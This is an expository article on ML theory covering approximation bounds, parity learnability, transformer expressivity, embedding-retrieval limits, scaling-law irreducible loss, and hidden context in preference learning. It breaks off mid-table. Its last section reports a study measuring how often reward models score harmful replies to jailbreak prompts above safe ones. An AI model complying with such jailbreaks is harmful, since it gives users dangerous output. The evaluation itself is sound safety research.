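*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) identifies a large class of functions that networks can approximate with a manageable number of units. A function belongs to this class if, when it is written as a sum of waves, the total C of each wave's size times its frequency is finite. For any such function and every N, there is a network with N sigmoid units whose average squared error over a ball of radius r is at most (2rC)²/N. The rate 1/N does not depend on the number of inputs.

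The proof represents f as an average of infinitely many steps. If N of these steps are drawn at random and averaged, the expected squared error falls as 1/N. Similarly, the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

For example, the smooth hill exp(−|x|²/2) with d inputs has C of at most √d, so on a ball of radius 1 the bound is 4d/N. To guarantee a typical error of 0.01, or a squared error of 0.0001, the bound requires 40,000 units per input. This is 400,000 units for ten inputs and about 31 million for the 784 inputs of the small picture. Barron's error is an average over input points, whereas the staircase's error is small at every point, but this explains little of the difference in unit counts.

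Barron also compared networks with methods, such as regression on a preset list of terms, that fix their N building blocks in advance and adjust only the weights. Such methods cannot guarantee a squared error better than about (1/N)^(2/d) on the same class of functions. A network does better because its steps can be placed to suit the function being approximated.

For many functions, the constant C grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the bound does too. C also can't be calculated for many practical tasks. For example, nobody can write down the function that decides whether a photograph shows a cat, so nobody can add up its waves to find C.

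### Representable but not learnable: parity

Even a small network that computes the right function is of no use if training cannot find it. The classic example is parity. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

A small network can compute any parity. Let s be the number of 1s in the hidden positions, and let [z]₊ stand for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the most common activation function. Then

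s − 2[s − 1]₊ + 2[s − 2]₊ − 2[s − 3]₊ + …

equals 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s runs through 0, 1, 2, 3. This takes one unit for each hidden position, so n units always suffice and the class gap is zero.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, still fails. At each step it computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Write the labels as +1 and −1, let p_S(x) be the parity for the subset S, and let h(x) be the rate at which the model's output changes with one parameter. With squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is −2E[p_S(x)h(x)], where E averages over random inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. As a result, the squares of E[p_S(x)h(x)] over all 2ⁿ subsets add up to E[h(x)²], and their average is E[h(x)²]/2ⁿ.

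With 100 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden subset is typically about 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of h, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. Estimating the gradient from a sample also adds random error, which would be larger than this part unless the sample had around 10³⁰ examples. Training therefore takes almost the same path for nearly every hidden subset and learns nothing.

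Another algorithm, elimination, solves the problem easily. Each labelled example is an equation in 100 unknowns, each 0 or 1, and a little over 100 random examples are enough to solve for them. So the data contain enough information to solve the problem, but gradient descent cannot extract it. The whole gap between the trained model and the goal is therefore optimization error.

Michael Kearns proved a general theorem of this kind in the 1990s for all algorithms that see the data only through averages. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this difficulty appears during training. It studies tree tensor networks, which are mathematically simpler relatives of neural networks that can also represent every parity. It proves that from any parameter setting that is not already the best, some path leads to a lower loss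 without the loss ever rising along the way. The obstacles are plateaus, because the loss is extremely flat around a half-learned parity and becomes flatter as the number of bits grows.

Deep learning works on real tasks, so they are evidently easier to learn than parity. Furman and colleagues conclude that practical targets must have some structure that parities lack, and that an explanation of why training succeeds must identify that structure. Universal approximation theorems cannot provide this explanation because they apply to parities too.

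### Data, range and the choice of function

Building an approximation to f from steps and bumps requires knowing f. In training, the developer has only a finite set of examples. If all they know besides those examples is that the slope is at most 1, each example constrains f only nearby. Determining f to within 0.01 everywhere then takes about one example per piece, which for ten inputs again means 10¹⁷. Practical learning needs far fewer because the functions involved have more structure and because training favours some fits over others. The theorem doesn't address either of these, so a class rich enough to approximate everything can still leave a large estimation error.

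The guarantee also covers only inputs in K. A network of sigmoids can match a sine wave between 0 and 10 to any desired accuracy. Far outside that range, each unit's output is near 0 or 1, so the network's output is nearly constant while the sine wave keeps oscillating. Landgrebe and Smith object to using the theorem as evidence about intelligence because people act in open environments whose range keeps changing. They add that the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate. Both points hold even if one rejects their wider claim that machines cannot reach general intelligence.

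For the target gap, the theorem's most important omission is that it gives no basis for choosing f, because it applies equally to every f. In the hospital example, some network comes within a dollar of the average cost for every patient record. If severity of illness is a continuous function of the record, another network approximates it just as well, and a third approximates the costs with every billing error included.

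### What can a transformer compute?

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token gather information from others in the sequence. Halverson describes a universal approximation theorem for transformers by Chulhee Yun and colleagues. Transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded, closed domain if the inputs mark each token's position.

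Here too, the size of the network is chosen after the function and the tolerance. A finished model has a fixed number of layers, rounds its numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, and has to handle inputs of very different lengths. Theorists therefore ask which yes-or-no questions about a string a transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer at every length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the answers, which depend mainly on precision, the number of bits in each stored number, and on the number of *reasoning tokens*, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back before it answers.

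| Bits of precision | Reasoning tokens | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, or about log n | At most AC⁰ |
| About log n | None, or about log n | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | Polynomial in n | Everything decidable in polynomial time |
| About log n | Unlimited | Everything a computer can decide |

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in n. TC⁰ also allows majority-vote gates. The third row holds for a simplified form of attention that uses only the best-matching positions.

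Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that parity of the whole string is not in AC⁰. A transformer with fixed precision therefore cannot compute it for strings of every length. This is a limit of the model class, so no training method or dataset can remove it. If precision grows logarithmically with string length, which takes only about 20 bits for a million tokens, a transformer can count the 1s and so compute parity.

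In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) show that one type of fixed-precision transformer, which has no information about positions, recognizes exactly the class of patterns that a simple machine can check by moving between a finite number of states and never returning to a state it has left. Parity is outside this class because a machine that checks it has to switch back and forth between "even" and "odd". They also trained transformers on a range of artificial languages and tested them on longer strings. The models were perfect on every language inside the class and made errors on every language outside it, whatever the learning rate or random starting point. Commercial models do have information about positions, so their exact limit is different.

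Reasoning tokens help because one pass through a transformer has a fixed number of steps, and some problems need a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. For example, a model can compute the parity of a string of bits by writing a running tally after each bit, so that each step uses only the previous tally and one new bit. Halverson describes this kind of reasoning as using test-time computation to gain expressive power. The model class of a modern language model therefore depends on how many tokens it may write as well as on its parameters.

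Many of the proofs behind the table use attention or precision that real models do not have. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, instead use standard attention with rounded numbers. They prove that depth and width proportional to the logarithm of the running time are enough to simulate any computer program by writing out its steps. They estimate that the common 16-bit format suffices for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary alone, its size has to grow only with the logarithm of the memory the program uses.

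Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole record failed once it passed a certain length. Making the second kind of model larger helped, as the theory predicted. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although precision was the limit in earlier theory. They stress that being able to represent a task does not guarantee that a model can learn it, since transformers are hard to train even on some simple pattern-matching tasks that they can represent.

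### One vector per document

The class gap is easiest to find in designs that force a lot of information through a narrow output. Many search systems turn each document into one list of, say, 1,024 numbers, called an *embedding*, and store it. A second model turns each query into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products to get a score, and returns the k documents with the highest scores. This is fast because the system embeds each document only once.

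Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that such a system cannot return every possible set of documents by a clear margin. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the right and wrong documents. Two queries with different answers must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

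(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for sets of 2 documents, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The LIMIT dataset tests real systems on 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are right. The right answers cover nearly all the pairs that can be formed from 46 of the people. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles when they could return 100 results per query. On a small version with only the 46 relevant profiles and two results per query, the best embedding model found less than 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once and answered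 every query correctly. BM25, an old method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on the full dataset, but lost 89% of its score on the small version when synonyms replaced the words in the profiles.

Later work shows that these scores mostly measure something other than the class gap. Weller and colleagues themselves found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles if an optimizer can set the vectors directly, and the models they tested had at least 1,024 at full size. They also increased the number of documents until this direct optimization failed, and extrapolated to a limit of about 4 million documents for pairs in 1,024 dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, point to a 1985 construction that can retrieve any set of k documents with only 2k + 1 dimensions, which is five for pairs, however many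 documents there are. Its margin may be far too small to survive rounding, so it is of little practical use. But they also prove that a nearly optimal margin for n documents needs only on the order of k log n dimensions, and that this many are necessary if every set of k must be retrievable. In their own experiments, a different loss function succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the one behind the 4 million estimate, so that estimate reflects the training method at least as much as the geometry.

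Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two causes on 20 search datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and used an optimizer, which was given the right answers, to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with a small model's 768-dimensional embeddings. Trained models that had to compute the query vector from the text rarely retrieved 50%, and often less than 25%. On one group of datasets, training one of these models further on similar queries raised its score to 98% on the training queries but only to 25% on new ones. The limits of the model class explained little of the shortfall there, and most of it was a failure to generalize. Wikum and colleagues also use parities to construct a search task in which a small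 network could produce perfect query vectors, but learning to do so from averages over the data takes exponentially long.

Some kinds of query exceed what a single vector can hold. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) considers queries that combine m requirements and allow several ways to meet each one, such as a shirt that is red or blue, and cotton or linen. It constructs a family of such queries and documents for which a single vector needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while a system that stores many vectors per document needs a total size that grows only like m⁶. The constants in the construction are huge, so the proof does not establish what happens at the scale of a real shop. To test this, the researchers built a benchmark of 50,000 products with queries of this form. Systems with many vectors did 2 to 10 times as well as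 single-vector systems before further training and about twice as well after it. The gap persisted when both kinds of vector came from the same underlying model. The limited model class probably explains at least part of the gap, although the results of Wikum and colleagues show that a single-vector model can also fail on tasks it could represent.

Adding parameters may not help here if the embedding dimension stays the same. According to *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026), earlier studies of how search models improve with size held that dimension fixed. A model can gain billions of parameters and still have to represent its answer with the same 1,024 numbers.

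### Is capacity still a bottleneck?

Many researchers consider the question settled. Landgrebe and Smith, who are otherwise sceptical about AI, accept from the theorem that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Kratsios and colleagues call approximation power "a baseline rather than a differentiator" and recommend comparing architectures by how well they train and what they tend to learn.

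For large language models on ordinary tasks this is mostly right, but the theorem alone does not establish it. The theorem lets the network grow until it fits, whereas a real system has a fixed size, precision and output format, and each of these can exclude the function its developers want. Developers can often relax these limits with small changes. In the proofs about transformers, it is enough to increase depth and width modestly or let the model write more reasoning tokens. The limit on single-vector search, however, comes from the output format, so the remedy is to store more vectors per document or let a model read the documents together with the query.

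A developer has to know which error a model has to choose a remedy. In search, Wikum and colleagues could identify the error by computing the best possible answer and comparing the trained model with it. Nobody can compute the best parameters for a large language model, so its developers have to estimate the class gap from how the loss falls as models grow.

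## What does the irreducible loss in a scaling law measure?

When developers plot a language model's loss against its size, the curve drops steeply at first, then flattens above zero. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such curves. Many scaling laws include a constant, the *irreducible loss*, which the loss would approach if the model and its data grew without limit. If this constant is the lowest loss that any model could reach, then a model's distance above it is the sum of its class gap, estimation error and optimization error. The fitted constant only approximates this minimum, and even the exact minimum would not measure how well the training target matches the goal.

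### Entropy and divergence

Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −log q when the model gave probability q to the token that occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/4 costs two. Suppose tokens occur with probabilities p(y) and the model gives them q(y). The expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits it in two:

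−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

expected loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The entropy depends only on the distribution of the tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on the model and is never negative. It equals −Σ p ln(q/p), and because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities match the data's exactly.

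Suppose a source produces the letter A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 1 bit on every A and 2 bits on every B or C, which averages 1.5 bits. A model that gives each letter a probability of 1/3 has a loss of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits every time. Training can remove the 0.085-bit difference but not the remaining 1.5 bits, because each letter is random. An overconfident model that gives A 90% and the others 5% each does worse than the model that gives each letter 1/3, with an average loss of 2.24 bits.

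In a real language model, the probabilities depend on the preceding text, so the entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token given that text. It equals the expected loss of the training target. The divergence equals the sum of the three bracketed terms in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition.

### Three generations of formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data were plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters followed

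L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They measured loss in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give (one nat is 1.44 bits). Similar power laws held for the amount of data and of computation.

This law has no constant term. If it held at every size, the loss would reach 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and then keep falling towards zero, so a large enough model could predict almost every word. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the minimum loss must be above zero because the entropy of language is, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching that minimum and did not estimate it.

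Later in 2020 Tom Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, fitted the loss of image, video and mathematics models with a power law plus a constant, L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Using the identity above, they interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the divergence. They concluded that models with billions of parameters were almost perfect models of photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels.

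Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then varied model size and data together. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. They derived this form from a sum much like Bottou and Bousquet's. The constant E = 1.69 stands for the entropy of the text. The term in N is the class gap. The term in D combines the estimation and optimization errors, since the models typically went through their data only once.

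The formula shows how much of a model's loss comes from each source. The table applies it to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind language models trained with the same amount of computation, and to two hypothetical successors of Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Constant | Class gap | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
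| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.69 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher has a smaller class gap than Chinchilla but a much larger data term, so its loss is higher. Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tests. On these figures, the class gap was already the smallest part of the loss in 2022, at about 4% of Chinchilla's total. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and halves the loss that remains above the constant. A second tenfold increase in both would halve that remainder again, so it would lower the loss by half as much as the first.

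### How firm is the constant?

Nobody has observed a loss of 1.69 on this text. The formula gives about 2.05 at the largest model size and the largest token count in the experiments, 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and any lower value is an extrapolation.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI read the data points off the published figures and fitted the same formula again. They got a constant of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original fit's 1.94. But only 0.16 of that loss is above the constant, compared with 0.25 in the original fit, so the estimate of how much loss more scale could remove is more than a third smaller.

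New experiments support including a constant. A pure power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and adding a constant makes the line bend as the loss approaches that constant. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found such a bend in the lowest loss achievable for a given amount of computation. The value of the constant is much harder to establish than the existence of the bend, and *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) sensibly calls its fitted constant the "estimated irreducible loss".

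The constant E can also be larger than the entropy of the text. It includes all the loss that neither more parameters nor more data would remove, and some of that loss can come from regularities that this kind of model never learns. As an extreme example, take a corpus of random 100-bit strings, each followed by its parity over a fixed, hidden subset of positions. The parity bit has zero entropy given the bits before it. But gradient descent cannot find the rule, so transformers of every size would have a loss of one bit there, and a scaling law fitted to them would include that bit in E.

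Evidence that this happens with ordinary text comes from papers that describe E as entropy but report that it changes. *Fast and Simplex* (2025), which proposes a new form of attention, states that E corresponds to the entropy of natural text, and also that most published improvements to models and optimizers only shift E and leave the exponent unchanged. But entropy is a property of the text, so if a better optimizer lowers E on the same text, the older value must have included some loss that the older method could not remove. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models that do not write strictly from left to right and got a higher constant than Chinchilla's. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the text and the tokens may have differed.

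A fitted constant is therefore better read as the lowest loss that one family of models can reach when trained in one way. A model can be estimated to be close to that limit even when a different design could still learn a good deal more.

### More context, a lower floor

The entropy also depends on how much context the model can read. Suppose a letter ends "See you on", and any of the seven days would fit equally well. The next word then has an entropy of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. If the letter's first line names Thursday and the model can read that far back, the entropy is close to zero. Extra context never raises an ideal predictor's average uncertainty, because the predictor could ignore it. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss over passages of 1,024 tokens, so their results describe how predictable text is to a model that sees at most that much context.

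The size of the loss also depends on its unit, which is usually the average per token. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives a higher loss per token. If a model's total loss on a paragraph is 100 nats, its loss per token is 2 with 50 tokens and 2.5 with 40. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a measure that adjusts for this, and Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the problem in one comparison by measuring bits per byte of text. Chinchilla's loss in those units was 0.337 on computer code, 0.667 on general web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems.

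Chinchilla's mathematics score of 1.111 combines entropy with loss from arithmetic that the model could not do, and it does not separate the two. A program generated the problems with random numbers in them. Nobody could predict those numbers, but each answer follows from its question, so a perfect predictor would lose almost nothing on the answers.

### Distance to the corpus

If a model reaches the true floor, with no divergence left, it matches its training target, which is the frequency of each continuation in the corpus (the text it trained on).

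Suppose a corpus contains many statements about whether antibiotics cure colds, and 30% of them falsely claim that they do. A model at the floor gives the false claim a probability of 0.3. If it writes by sampling from its probabilities, it repeats the falsehood 30% of the time. Its average loss on the deciding word is 0.88 bits, and no model can do better on this corpus. A more truthful model has a much higher loss. With a probability of 99% on the true answer, the loss is 2.00 bits. With 100%, it is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to a claim that appears in the corpus.

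| Share of statements that are false | Loss at the floor (bits) | Loss of a model that gives the truth 99% (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 4.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 6.64 |

The irreducible loss is the same whether 30% or 70% of the statements are false, so we can't use it to tell whether the majority is right. It is lowest when everyone agrees, even if everyone is wrong. Economists had the same problem with wage surveys, where many different possibilities for the true wages fit the records equally well.

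Having the model always give its most probable answer works only when false statements are a minority. If 30% of the statements are false, the model would always be right, but if 70% are false, it would always be wrong.

Context can lower the loss floor without reducing how often a model repeats a falsehood overall. Suppose half of the statements come from a forum, where 55% are false, and half from a medical reference site, where 5% are. The overall rate is still 30%. A model that cannot tell the sources apart has a floor of 0.88 bits. If the surrounding text reveals the source, the floor drops to 0.64 bits, and a model at that floor writes the falsehood 55% of the time after forum-like text and 5% of the time after reference-like text. Its loss has fallen by more than a quarter because it has learned something valuable about who believes what, but averaged over the corpus, it still repeats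 the falsehood 30% of the time.

A developer can use this knowledge, for instance by opening every prompt in the style of the reference site. But the developer has to choose which site to imitate, because nothing in the loss favours the reference site.

The people who assembled the early corpora also selected for something other than truth. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points, which they took as a rough sign that people found the page interesting or useful. Hoffmann and colleagues used mostly web pages and books, with some news, computer code and a little Wikipedia. A different mixture would have had a different irreducible loss and a different training target, although the trade-off between model size and data changed little when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text alone and on code alone.

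Real language models have a loss above the irreducible floor, and they are usually trained further before anyone uses them. How often they state falsehoods therefore has to be measured by experiment, for example by asking models of different sizes the same questions.

### The 2026 loss figures

For several years the leading companies said little about their pretraining loss, the loss at the end of the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released its figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that the industry should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and OpenAI's chart shows its logarithm, which is the loss in nats. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points out that perplexity measures how well a model predicts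 the next token, not how well it solves tasks.

The figures cover 13 base models (models before any later training) since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

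Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these points, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

A score of 0.76 can be far below Hoffmann's constant of 1.69 without contradicting it, because code is more predictable than general text, as Chinchilla's scores show, and the tokens and the amount of context have probably changed too. Nobody has published an estimate of the floor for OpenAI's codebase, so we can't tell from the chart how much removable loss is left. The chart does show that a good deal was left at the end of 2025, though the slow decline of the previous years might have suggested otherwise.

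The acceleration is also hard to explain with a scaling law whose constants are fixed. Under such a law, each successive multiplication of model and data brings a smaller gain, as the rows for Chinchilla's imaginary successors show. A steeper fall needs either much faster growth in computation or a change in method that alters the constants. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a mixture of the two, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The break would then be a one-time catch-up, which gw treats as the default hypothesis that alternatives must improve on.

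The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. An uncorrected change would mainly distort the early part of the curve, since it came long before the break. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the test text is small.

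If the acceleration is real, it is good evidence of growing capability, though loss and capability don't always move together. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same base perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

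The opposite puzzle arose in 2026, when the loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

The figures don't measure how well a model meets the goal. The test text is code that OpenAI had accepted into its own codebase, so a lower loss means better prediction of what that codebase contains, including its bugs and bad habits. If a tenth of its functions omit a security check they need, a model at the irreducible loss omits the check about a tenth of the time. Better prediction would probably help a model recognise the omission as a mistake, but the loss still rewards it for reproducing the omission at the usual rate.

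The figures also leave out the stage of training in which developers try hardest to close the target gap. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Rewards define the training target in that stage, and the reward models that often supply them have their own scaling laws. Two systems could therefore start from base models with identical loss and end up differing greatly in how honest they are.

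Pachocki's plan for the metric fits this division. As Kaplan describes it, companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would use the loss to judge when a model is becoming powerful enough to need the check, but would need other evidence about how it behaves.

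## What if the intended answer depends on something the model or its labellers cannot see?

Suppose half of the patients with a given record need 10 milligrams of a drug and half need 20, depending on their weight, which the record leaves out. A model that reads only the record must give them all the same dose. Under squared loss the best dose is 15 milligrams, which is off by 5 for every patient, so the average squared error is 25.

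The same problem arises for any goal g(x, z) that depends on an input x, which the model sees, and a variable z, which it does not. Write ḡ(x) for the average of g over all cases with the same x. Then for every function f of x,

E[(g − f)²] = E[(ḡ − f)²] + E[(g − ḡ)²].

A better f can reduce the first term to zero. The second term is the variation that z causes among cases with the same x. It does not contain f, so it is the same for a network of any size.

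Whether this is a class gap or a target gap depends on what "every function" means in the definition of the training target. If it includes functions of weight, the target gives every patient the right dose, and the error of 25 is a class gap, because the model class contains only functions that ignore weight. If it includes only functions of the record, the target is 15 for everyone and the error is a target gap. On the first reading, the claim that scale removes the class gap needs an exception, because closing this gap requires a new input, not more parameters.

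### Learning from people who disagree

Unseen variables matter most in the stage of training that follows pretraining, when developers often show people two responses and ask which they prefer. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reward model assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

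P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

People's choices also depend on who they are, what instructions they received and sometimes what day it is, and the reward model usually receives none of this information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the model. They prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, the learned scores rank the options by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people choose an option over another from the set.

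The proof rests on what the scores must satisfy when the loss is lowest. At that point, the share of comparisons that the model expects each option to win equals the share it actually wins. The expected share rises with the option's score, so an option has a higher score exactly when it wins more often. (The researchers add a small penalty on large scores so that a lowest point always exists, and the ranking result still holds.)

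One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of American aid for low-income students. Suppose that including this information (option A) has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%, while leaving it out (option B) has a utility of 0 for everyone. The average utility of A is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so A is better on average. But if all users choose the option they prefer, A wins only 20% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this when u(B) − u(A) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so the reward model scores B about 1.39 higher than A. If A had a utility of 1,000 for the poorer students, its average utility would rise to 199.2, but the learned scores would not change.

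Since the theorem already allows every scoring function, a larger reward model would not help. This is a target gap, caused by the combination of labels and loss. If users had given the options numerical ratings, regression with squared loss would have recovered the average of 1.2. Using ratings also has a risk, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be risky.

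If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the ranking from preference learning still generally matches the ranking by average utility. The grant example does not meet this condition, because people disagree strongly about A and not at all about B.

Borda count also depends on how often the developers include each response in the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second type values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the second response ranks highest under Borda count. If the third makes up 4%, the first response ranks highest, even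 with unlimited data. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often this could matter. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then varied how often each answer appeared in the comparisons. The ranking of the answers could change for 306 questions, and the top answer could change for 136.

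In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from anonymous choices, because different truths can produce the same data, as in the wage example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, then for every method there are populations in which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average utility. When choices are nearly free of noise, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any other, achieves that best guarantee. Typical populations may lose much less than these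 worst cases.

### One reward model, two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful and honest response in half of the pairs, and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction for each pair, so the instruction is hidden context.

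The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model | Training choices | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
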